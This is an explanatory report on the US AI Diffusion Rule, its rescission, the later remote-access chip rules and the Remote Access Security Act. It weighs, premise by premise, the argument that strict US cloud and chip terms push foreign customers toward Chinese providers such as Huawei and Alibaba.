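# Whether US Cloud Rules Push Customers toward Chinese Cloud and AI Providers

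## The AI Diffusion Rule and what it asked of cloud providers

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation of January 2025 that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, issued it one week before President Biden left office. Opponents argued that such strict terms for chips and the cloud services that run on them would send customers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa to Chinese suppliers. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026. Critics of newer US restrictions on remote access to AI chips now make the same argument.

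### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider owns computers in large data centers and rents them out over the internet. Customers, such as banks and ministries, pay for what they use instead of buying and housing the machines themselves. In the most basic service, called infrastructure as a service, the provider supplies processing power and storage, and the customer brings the software. Providers also sell the use of finished AI models. The customer's program sends questions to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest US providers.

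An "AI stack" is the set of layers needed to run AI: chips, the software that drives them, data centers, cloud services, models and applications. Customers can take different layers from different countries. For example, an Indonesian startup could run a Chinese model on American chips in a Singaporean company's data center, and it would not be obvious whose customer the startup is.

Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a think-tank commentary published the day the rule came out, lists Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as the Chinese companies that US industry expected to gain from it. Alibaba is an e-commerce group that runs Alibaba Cloud and develops the Qwen AI models. Huawei makes telecoms equipment, runs Huawei Cloud and designs its own AI chips, called Ascend. Tencent runs Tencent Cloud, the messaging app WeChat and a large video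 game business.

### How US law reaches chips abroad

The legal tool is the export license, a government permission to ship a controlled item, and it is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, the act lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and require a license to export them, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them to someone else within the same country.

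Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. The United States regulates these chips through the "foreign direct product" rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chips depend on some of these, as the law firm Gibson Dunn points out in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), so a sale from Taiwan to Kenya can need a US license.

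In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS gave the opinion that providing computing power through a cloud is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could therefore rent time on one in a third country. BIS had little direct control over such rentals, so it required importers of the chips to accept conditions on how they used them and whom they served.

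In January 2024, BIS proposed that US cloud infrastructure providers, and the foreign firms that resell their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers over cybersecurity and was separate from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had not finalized it when Biden left office. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on which the reporting requirement was based, and it is unclear whether the identity checks will come into force.

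### The unit of measurement

The AI Diffusion Rule counted computing power, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Its unit was total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip, the export regulations define it as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (length in bits of the numbers involved).

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 495 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 2 by 495 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. For a whole order, the exporter adds up the TPP of all the chips. Dividing that total by 15,800 gives the order's size in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total TPP. TPP is a theoretical peak, so it leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

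### Three tiers of countries

BIS had already extended its chip licensing requirements beyond China in 2023, to countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials worried that Chinese users were accessing chips there remotely or through shell companies. Case-by-case licensing was slow. The Carnegie Endowment describes months of negotiation before the Emirati company G42 could get Nvidia chips, and presents the new rule as an attempt to replace such deals with a standard procedure.

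In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as the rule is formally titled, the license requirement became worldwide. How BIS would treat an application then depended on the country:

- Tier One was the United States and 18 partners. Six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The other 12 were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. A broad exception let companies from these places import chips almost freely.
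- Tier Three was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. BIS would presume that it should deny a license, much as before.
- Tier Two was everyone else. It took in the Gulf states, nearly all of Southeast Asia and most of Africa, but also India, Israel and a good part of NATO and the European Union.

Treatment under the rule depended on the owner's nationality as well as the data center's location. A data center in Germany with an Emirati parent company would not have qualified for the Tier One exception, and a Chinese company's subsidiary fell under Tier Three wherever it operated.

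### Four ways into a Tier Two country

Small orders needed no license. The rule (BIS, 2025) allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year. The White House put this at about 1,700 advanced chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries could not each claim an allowance. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit and would not pass the chips to prohibited users, and the seller had to send that certificate to BIS.

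Anything larger needed a license and was subject to the country cap. BIS would presume approval until a country's licenses for 2025 through 2027 totaled 790 million TPP, or just under 50,000 H100s, and would refuse applications after that. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and a government that gave the United States suitable assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent. Each application had to include a purchase order, and licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

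The two remaining ways were for companies that BIS had vetted in advance, called validated end users. A vetted company needed no license for each shipment, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that the company's chips did not count toward the country's cap. The owner of the chips had to apply, which in practice meant the cloud provider or data center company, not the customers renting from it.

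Companies from any country outside Tier Three could seek national status, one country at a time. This status had its own ceiling, which rose every quarter until 2027. Gibson Dunn explains that BIS set the ceilings about one chip generation, or 12 months, behind the cluster size it thought necessary to train the most advanced models.

Only companies from Tier One countries could get universal status, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the obvious candidates. One approval covered most of the world. A company with this status could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside Tier One, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

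| Way into a Tier Two country | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licenses, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Licenses, with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National status, per company and country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National status, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
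| National status, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| Universal status, per company and country | 7% of the company's total | varies |

Critics and journalists cited the country cap more than any other number in the rule, but it is misleading on its own. A US cloud company with universal status and the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's entire cap, and none of them would have counted toward it. Three such companies could have put 210,000 there. The cap would have most restricted local companies that wanted to own a lot of chips and could not, or would not, get national status.

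### The conditions on approved operators

Validated end user status came with strict security requirements. Within a year of the rule's publication, an approved operator's data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's security standards for clouds that hold its unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The core server areas could not have windows, and the operator needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

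Several conditions concerned China directly. The operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies, and it had to disclose joint ventures with them and any Chinese shareholdings that were not very small. A Gulf company could not have kept its approval if it had built half of its AI business on Nvidia chips and half on Huawei's most advanced chips.

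The operator also had to report on its chips at each facility twice a year, keep records for five years, and open them to BIS on request. A company with universal status had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data center in a new location. A company with national status had to give BIS a list of its current customers. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could prove that their chips were still in the approved country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. National status also depended on an arrangement between the two governments, and BIS could revoke it if either government withdrew.

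An approved operator could sell almost everything that a cloud customer normally buys. The rule distinguished between training, which means building a model from large amounts of data, and inference, which means running a finished one. Approved operators could offer inference and API access to customers in Tier Two without special permission. They could not, without authorization, train the most powerful closed models in Tier Two countries or rent out computing power for that purpose to companies from those countries. Providers using the Tier One exception had to promise to follow the same restrictions, so they could not avoid them by serving the customer from a Tier One country such as Germany.

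"Most powerful" meant a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and whose weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, were not public. Carnegie Endowment noted that no model existing at the time met the threshold, which would also rise as freely downloadable models improved. A bank in Nairobi would have faced no new restriction on using a chatbot on Microsoft's cloud. The rule would have affected most customers indirectly, if at all, by limiting how much capacity their provider could install nearby.

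### From publication to rescission

The rule took legal effect when BIS released it on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. BIS put up a web page for tracking each country's use of its cap. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it had told officials not to enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* records that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. The caps were therefore never enforced, and there are no sales figures to show what effect they would have had.

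The formal repeal took another 18 months. In February 2026 BIS sent a draft final rule to the White House for review. BIS's published agenda described the project as rescinding portions of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the agency withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, though the Commerce Department was acting as if it were gone. The older controls also caused confusion, and that month BIS had to confirm that its 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

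On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It did so in a new rule that requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the US government can still claim authority over a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Kenya.

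## The argument that strict US terms help China, premise by premise

Opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule usually put their case in one sentence: if American companies can't sell, Chinese companies will. The case rests on five premises, and any of them could be false:

1. US terms impose a cost that customers notice.
2. Chinese suppliers can meet the demand.
3. Customers who face the cost turn to Chinese suppliers.
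4. Customers who move stay.
5. The move would not have happened anyway.

For the argument to work, all five premises must hold for the same customers. The caps may affect a developer in Malaysia who wants 100,000 chips, but they do not affect a bank in Kenya that rents a chatbot. If the developer signs with Huawei for two years and then returns to a US provider, US companies lose some revenue but China gains no lasting position. If an Egyptian ministry would have chosen Huawei for its prices whatever the US rules were, the rules did not cause US companies to lose that customer.

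### Which terms would put customers off

Microsoft and Oracle, which both run large clouds, opposed the rule but objected to different parts of it. Microsoft's objection was narrower. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attacked the quantity caps and the Tier Two label. He wrote that customers in countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing power in future. In this version of the argument, the harm comes from doubt about supply, which customers can feel years before any cap takes effect. Smith wanted to keep the security standards for data centers, the strict duties on their operators and the restrictions on how customers use AI.

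This position suited Microsoft, which was asking the government to remove the limits on Tier Two countries and keep the security conditions. The limits would have restricted its growth. It could have met the rule's requirement to keep half its computing power at home with little difficulty, because it planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. The security conditions would have been hardest on smaller cloud companies, as Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the think tank RAND, pointed out in Frazier, Heim and colleagues' *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a podcast recorded two days after the rule came out.

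Oracle wanted the whole rule withdrawn. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president there, wrote three essays against it in under seven weeks. *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) objected mainly to the country quotas and the short list of favored countries in an early draft. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) also objected to the burden of complying with the audits, the reports and FedRAMP High, a standard that most commercial data centers do not meet. *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025) argued that no data center abroad could meet that standard, because it requires a location under US jurisdiction. Heim thought that the big cloud companies already met nearly all the requirements. Both could be right, since a company can have the required guards and access controls but still be unable to certify a data center in Malaysia.

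Some of Glueck's numbers are weak. In January he wrote that the rule would shrink the world chip market for US companies by 80 percent. He shows no calculation, and his footnote links to a newspaper article. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites industry data that place more than 75 percent of AI data center capacity in Tier One countries. By that measure, US companies could have lost every sale outside Tier One and still kept three quarters of the market. Glueck was writing about a draft and may have had future demand in mind, but even so, it is hard to arrive at 80 percent.

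In February, Glueck divided the 25 percent limit for Tier Two as a whole by the 7 percent limit for a single country, and concluded that 143 countries "effectively" shrank to three and a half. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from another Washington think tank, used the same reasoning to argue that each company would concentrate on three big markets and leave most of the others short. That follows only if the company uses its full 7 percent in each country it picks. It could instead have put 1 percent in each of 25 countries. Few African countries would have wanted close to 7 percent of Microsoft's worldwide computing power, though they would have been competing with India and Brazil for a share of the 25 percent.

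Oracle also had a reason of its own to dislike the 7 percent limit. According to CSIS, Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the limit there. Microsoft had more room because its total was larger.

Nvidia opposed the rule too, arguing that it would push buyers toward other technology. Capping its customers would also limit its own sales. It had a $4.3 billion partnership with the conglomerate YTL in Malaysia, the country that CSIS expected the rule to hurt most. Nvidia also wants to sell more in China, which gives it a reason to oppose export controls in general.

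Heim replied that most of the world would barely notice the rules, because hardly any company outside the favored countries had planned a cluster of 100,000 chips and anyone could still use AI services over the internet. Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), agreed about the practical effect but thought Frazier and colleagues' listeners should take the insult seriously. Egan said governments often control who gets a scarce technology but normally do it in private, whereas the United States had published a ranking of countries.

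The Trump administration gave this as a reason for dropping the rule in May 2025. According to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, BIS objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS "seems to have accepted" the critics' fear that competitors would fill the gap. When the rule was dropped, nobody had tested whether the critics were right about customers.

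### Whether more chips can make up for weaker ones

Smith treated it as obvious that Tier Two countries would turn to China, but gave no evidence that China had anything to sell them. Brookings simply expected that new chipmakers outside the United States would gladly take the business. Only Oracle's Glueck explained how a weaker supplier could win. AI chips work in parallel, so a buyer with slower chips can add more of them. Glueck called this "Mario's Law", after the video game character, because these chips were first used for gaming. He expected the Chinese government to subsidize the extra cost.

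Using more chips can partly make up for weaker ones, but it also takes more electricity. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) compares two chips of the time. Nvidia's GB200 performs 2,500 trillion operations per second and draws 1,200 watts, while Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion and draws 750 watts. Matching one GB200 therefore takes about 3.2 Ascends and 2,400 watts, or twice the power. A Gulf state with cheap energy could accept that. The bigger difficulty is that Huawei would have to make more than three chips for every one of Nvidia's, and Anthropic doubted that Chinese factories could make that many. It also thought that Chinese chip software was years behind.

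Heim looked for signs of Chinese AI chips abroad and found almost none. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of about 800 notable AI models. The hardware was known for about 250 of them, and two of those were trained on Huawei chips. A colleague who surveyed data centers around the world found few with Chinese chips. This is decent evidence about January 2025, but the database covers the training of models, and most cloud customers only want to run them. Heim also recommended checking again every six months or year. CSIS similarly concluded that China could not replace Nvidia abroad in the short term but might narrow the gap later.

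### What else a customer could do

Even a customer who is fed up with US terms and has a Chinese offer on the table need not take it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have had at least four other choices:

- Wait for better terms. Egan expected the Trump administration to move countries between tiers in bilateral deals. Data center developers would have found waiting hardest, since, as CSIS points out, they have to repay their loans whether or not they have any chips.
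- Use an approved US provider. A company that could not buy 20,000 chips could rent them from Microsoft or Google. CSIS expected developers with empty buildings to lease them to such providers, and thought that this was how the rule would work in America's favor.
- Buy from an ally. Cloud companies from Japan or France could also apply for universal status, and customers could rent capacity in a Tier One country. CSIS expected Australia to pick up much of the demand that Malaysia could no longer serve.
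- Go without, or make do with less. Older chips and smaller models are good enough for many purposes. A ministry that wanted its own AI cluster could also drop the idea.

Customers who wait, rent from Google or go to an Australian data center all end up using American chips. When customers go without, US companies lose business, but Chinese companies don't gain it. So a survey that found Tier Two customers unhappy with US terms would not be enough on its own to show how many were about to sign with Alibaba.

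CSIS thought that a group of Tier Two countries might join neither camp and instead pool their money and computing power to build a modest AI stack of their own, which it called a "Third Way". The stack would run everyday applications but would not match Nvidia's best. These countries might design specialized chips for particular industries, or base chips on RISC-V, an open standard that no company owns, though CSIS acknowledged that RISC-V chips for AI were at an early stage. It also expected these countries to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China was the most active developer of those models, so a country could avoid Chinese clouds and still come to depend on Chinese models.

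Brookings made a similar prediction but gave China a larger role. It expected Brazil, India, Israel and the Emirates to invest in supply chains outside the reach of US law, and to build closer technology ties with China as they did so. Egan was skeptical that countries would pay for independence. She noted that governments have complained for eight or nine years about relying on China for critical minerals but have done little to change it. Advanced chips are harder to replace than most minerals.

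### Whether customers stay, and whether they would have left anyway

Smith and Glueck both argued that customers who move to Chinese providers would stay, based on a comparison with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei won a large share of the market early. Brookings was more worried about lost revenue. It argued that foreign sales pay for the next generation of American chips, so losing a market would also make those chips weaker.

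CSIS argued that lock-in would favor US providers, because the rule would steer Tier Two customers to US clouds, and after a few years there, moving to Huawei would be too expensive. Lock-in helps whichever provider gets the customer first, and in January 2025 that was usually an American company, so this premise supports the opponents' case less than they assumed. CSIS thought the advantage would last only while complying with US terms cost less than switching, the alternatives remained too inefficient for ordinary work, and China's own AI stack developed more slowly than Washington expected.

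The opponents said least about whether the shift would have happened anyway. Smith, Glueck and Brookings described what China would gain from the rule, but none compared that with what China would have gained without the rule. Egan doubted that the rule would make a substantial difference to China's progress, because the Chinese government was already doing everything it could to catch up. CSIS also expected China to continue its efforts regardless of US actions. If Egan and CSIS were right, Chinese providers would have had more to sell abroad even without the rule, so their growth alone could not show that the rule had caused it.

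### What the rule's supporters wanted

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, wanted BIS to keep the rule and make parts of it stricter. It pointed out that AI chips were in short supply and that American AI companies could not get enough of them. If Nvidia sells every chip its factories can make, a cap on Malaysia sends the chips to American buyers instead, and Nvidia loses no sales. This is a good answer to the worry about revenue but a weaker one to the worry about influence, since the Malaysian buyer still has no chips and may turn to Huawei. Anthropic thought such a buyer would have to accept US terms because it could not get large amounts of advanced computing power elsewhere.

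Anthropic had its own stake in the matter. It needs a lot of computing power, and caps on foreign buyers would have left more for companies like it. It also competes with Chinese AI developers.

Think-tank supporters were less attached to the rule's details. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed its security aims but suggested "cap-like restrictions" for countries that could overtake the United States in AI, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also called for keeping small sales easy everywhere and doing more to promote American AI abroad.

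Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended keeping the rule's tiers but revising much of their content. The favored group would expand to include the entire EU, Israel and Switzerland, and other countries would have a clearer way to join. India would get a higher cap. Trusted cloud companies would still have to keep most of their computing power at home, but the 7 percent limit would be removed because it did little for security. Carnegie also took the risk of losing customers seriously, calling China a "latent but real source of competition" that could surge if Washington imposed excessive restrictions on American companies building abroad.

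Smith and Carnegie both wanted fewer friendly countries in the middle tier, no 7 percent limit, and strict security for big data centers. They disagreed mostly about whether any caps should remain.

Some supporters wanted tougher terms for small orders. Anthropic wanted to lower the license-free limit of 1,700 H100-equivalents, worth about $40 million, because smugglers could exploit it. Carnegie suggested starting the limit at about 300 and doubling it annually for three years. A university or startup in Africa would have been far more likely to reach the license-free limit than its country's overall cap.

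The think tanks do not sell chips or cloud services, so their interests are less direct. CSIS says no sponsor paid specifically for its paper, and Brookings says it has a diverse range of funders. RAND had a reputation to defend, because Glueck had named it as one possible source of the rule's numbers.

### The same argument against the Remote Access Security Act

In June 2026 Glueck used the argument again, against the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give BIS clear power over cloud rentals, which the agency has long held are not exports. The bill's sponsors present it as extending existing controls to the cloud in Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) calls it urgently needed. *Remote Access Security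 Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent.

The House passed the bill in January 2026, and the Senate had not voted on it by July 30, according to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Cloud companies have a practical reason to worry because they have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that a rental is not an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access* (2026) points out.

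Glueck (2026), in *How we win*, claims that the bill would lock American AI infrastructure out of "somewhere between 30 to 45 percent of the global market" and make US dominance "mathematically impossible". He gives no source or calculation for the figure, and does not say whether the market means customers, revenue or computing power. The essay also cites a remark by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that America would be winning if its technology made up 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years. Glueck probably says "mathematically" because a country shut out of 30 percent of the market could have at most 70 percent, which is below Sacks's threshold.

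To lose that much, US providers would have to lose far more than the Chinese companies that train AI models on rented chips. Glueck reads the bill as banning all cloud services for all Chinese customers, and for any other customer that employs a Chinese citizen. The text in U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), as its sponsors introduced it, is much narrower:

- It bans nothing by itself. It allows the government to write rules.
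- It covers only infrastructure as a service, and only equipment and software on the US control list.
- The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the use poses a serious risk, for example because someone is training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build.
- It applies to governments and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to any person "subject to the jurisdiction" of those governments.

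Glueck's point about employees probably comes from that last phrase. It could be read to include a Chinese engineer at a German carmaker, and BIS could in theory write a rule that strict. The House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* is broader and refers to any "foreign person" using any network connection. IAPS thinks the House version would probably cover finished software, including AI models, but that the Senate version is too narrow to stop Chinese companies from training models on more fully managed services. Freshfields notes that under either version, BIS would decide which countries and products to control. The 30 to 45 percent figure could at best apply to the harshest rules BIS might write.

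The bill also affects different customers than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited buyers in Malaysia and Kenya, whom the United States wanted to keep as customers. The bill is aimed mainly at Chinese companies, and its sponsors would count it as a success if those companies went back to Chinese clouds with fewer and weaker chips. The argument works here only if Kenyan customers leave for an indirect reason. Glueck's is that American providers would lose Chinese revenue, build fewer data centers, and leave the rest of the world to competitors. The revenue loss would have to be very large, so his reasoning depends heavily on the figure he does not explain.

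Glueck also changed his view of America's lead. In December 2024 he called its lead in cloud computing "currently insurmountable", but by June 2026 he put its lead in chips and AI models at months, not years. A lead that short makes it easier to believe that Chinese suppliers could step in.

BIS issued a rule in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing the loophole for rented chips. The rule attaches the license requirement to the chips, which BIS already had the power to control, so the operator of a data center in Singapore or Malaysia now has to consider who its tenants are before ordering from Nvidia.

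## Which US terms could make a customer leave

US export rules can cost a foreign customer money, make it wait, or stop it from buying. Five kinds of terms can do this: paperwork and customer checks, security certification, license delay, quantity caps, and uncertainty about future rules. Most of these terms apply to whoever owns the chips, so what a customer notices depends largely on whether it rents computing power or buys the hardware.

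### Renters, owners and governments

When a bank in Nairobi rents cloud services, its provider handles the export licenses and passes on any cost or delay. A Malaysian company that buys chips for its own data center has to deal with the US rules itself, as does a government that wants its own AI computing capacity. The government may also dislike needing US permission.

The AI Diffusion Rule treated owners differently depending on their home country. BIS intended to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days and could not add to the published conditions. The rule set no deadline for national status, the highest status a Malaysian or Emirati company could get, and BIS could add requirements depending on the country.

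If Google had wanted to put 60,000 H100s into a data center in Malaysia in the second quarter of 2025, universal status would have let it ship them after giving notice, as long as it had enough computing power elsewhere to stay under its 7 percent limit. A local developer that wanted the same number for a neighboring data center couldn't have used ordinary licenses, because 60,000 H100s was more than the cap for the whole country. It would have needed national status, whose ceiling that quarter was 949.5 million TPP, or just over 60,000 H100s, and it would have had to wait for BIS and for an arrangement between the two governments.

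A Malaysian bank would probably rent from whichever provider had chips. The rule would then steer the bank toward Google, while the developer would lose a tenant and have a new reason to approach Huawei. Both effects could happen in the same town, so counting only the bank or only the developer would misjudge the rule's effect.

The rule that replaced it also treats US companies more favorably than foreign ones. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. If those reports are filed, Google can import chips into Malaysia without the license a Malaysian company would need.

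### Paperwork and customer checks

Providers and exporters bear most of the paperwork. BIS's standard estimate for preparing and submitting an export license application is about half an hour, but this excludes most of the effort, which goes into finding out who owns a customer. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, data centers and chip exporters are expected to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership among their customers.

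Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most cloud customers would have noticed little beyond the questions they might have to answer about their shareholders. A cloud provider helping a company from outside the favored countries train one of the most powerful closed models was supposed to ask whether the company planned to export it. BIS allowed customers to fine-tune even the most powerful closed models, as a bank might do to adapt one to its own documents, provided the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original.

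Local owners had more to lose because applicants for national status had to list potential customers as well as report current ones twice a year. A data center company might not want to tell a foreign government whom it was trying to sign, and some of those customers might not want to be listed. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a guide to complying with the rules, advised owners to consider how willing they were to disclose trade secrets to the US government.

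Fixed costs are also a larger burden for small companies. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $1 million a year. For an owner with 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, that is 2.5 percent of the chips' value each year. For a company with 100,000 H100s at the same price, it is about 0.04 percent. The large provider could absorb the cost without its customers noticing, but the small one would have to raise prices or accept a lower profit.

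### Security certification

The cost of certification goes beyond paperwork, but published figures are hard to find, even from its strongest critics. Glueck, the Oracle executive, wrote that the requirements would "fundamentally change the economics" of building data centers around the world. He gave no figure, although Oracle had been through FedRAMP High certification and was well placed to provide one. CSIS also said that national status came at "a considerable cost" without estimating it.

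To get approval to buy Nvidia chips in bulk, an operator had to show that it no longer depended on anything on a US Federal Communications Commission list of equipment and services considered a security risk. The list includes telecoms equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Huawei sells network equipment widely in Africa and Southeast Asia, so an operator there might have had to pay to replace working equipment before it could get approval. Buying Huawei's AI chips would not have required this. Of the security conditions, this one seems most likely to have pushed away a company that already had Chinese suppliers.

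Certification could even be an advantage for a renter. A bank might pay a little more for the service, but it has to convince its regulator that its data is safe, and an annual outside audit helps with that.

Governments have a different problem with the same terms, because a ministry that builds its own data center often does so to depend less on foreigners. Under the rule, it would have had to let BIS review its records, including on site, and explain any ties its staff had to China. It could have found these requirements unacceptable even if it met every technical standard.

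### License delay

A developer waiting for a license may already be paying for an empty building. If it has borrowed $500 million at 8 percent a year (hypothetical but plausible numbers), it pays $3.3 million in interest for each month of delay, or $20 million for six months. The chips also age, and if a new generation comes out about once a year, a six-month wait uses up half the time in which the developer's chips would have been the newest available.

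The best-known delay is the months of negotiation before the Emirati company G42 got Nvidia chips under the earlier rules. But G42's past ties to Chinese companies worried US officials, so its wait is a poor guide to an ordinary buyer's.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have shortened the wait for approved US cloud providers, which could have given their 180 days' notice while they were still building. It probably would have lengthened the wait for local owners without approval. They could generally have gotten a license only for the quantity in their purchase order, and would have had to apply again for more chips.

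Cloud customers notice delays when a provider is late to open a nearby data center, but many can use one in another country in the meantime. This is harder for a hospital that has to keep patient data in its own country, or for a service that needs very fast responses. Microsoft argued that it needed data centers abroad partly so that local businesses and consumers could use AI services without a noticeable lag.

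### Quantity caps

A cap is the only one of the five terms that ends in a flat refusal. The country cap and the small-order limit are easier to judge in chips than in TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule set them at 790,000,000 and 26,900,000 TPP, and BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* confirms the second figure. At about 15,800 TPP per H100:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

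CSIS reports the same two results, and the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same country cap.

The more powerful the chips, the fewer a country could have had. The GB200 performs 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 40,000, so a country could have had about 20,000 of them.

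Glueck wrote that the very large data centers that can train the most advanced models hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The last column of this table assumes a data center with 200,000 H100s.

| Limit | H100s | GB200s | Share of one large data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 670 | under 1% |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 25% |
| Country cap with US agreement | 100,000 | 40,000 | 50% |

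One such data center would have used up the ordinary caps of four countries. That would have been a severe limit for a developer without national status planning a site of that size, but most countries had no such plans. A country with a few universities and hospitals running their own AI systems could have gone three years without getting near 50,000 H100s.

Small orders did not count toward a country's cap. Thirty buyers in one country, each using its full small-order allowance, could have imported 807 million TPP in a single year, more than the country's cap for all three years. CSIS doubted that BIS could detect a company that used up its allowance and then ordered more through another company.

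Glueck called the small-order exception "essentially a null set". He was writing about a draft and described its limits as caps on countries, whereas the published rule set a limit for each buyer. He was close to right about Oracle, since 1,700 chips a year for the whole company would be of little use to a global cloud provider. A university would rarely need more than that, but the exception did not cover sales through distributors, according to *New BIS License Type C75*, a US government notice to exporters. A university that normally bought its computers from a local dealer would have had to find an exporter willing to ship to it directly, or get a license.

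A cap can also cause problems before a country reaches it. CSIS noted that a buyer could not be sure any of the quota would be left by the time it completed a purchase. Companies would therefore apply early, before their orders were final, to hold a place. It was unclear how BIS would choose between companies if several applied at once for more than the remaining quota. A ministry planning a national AI cluster could have lost its share to a private developer that applied sooner.

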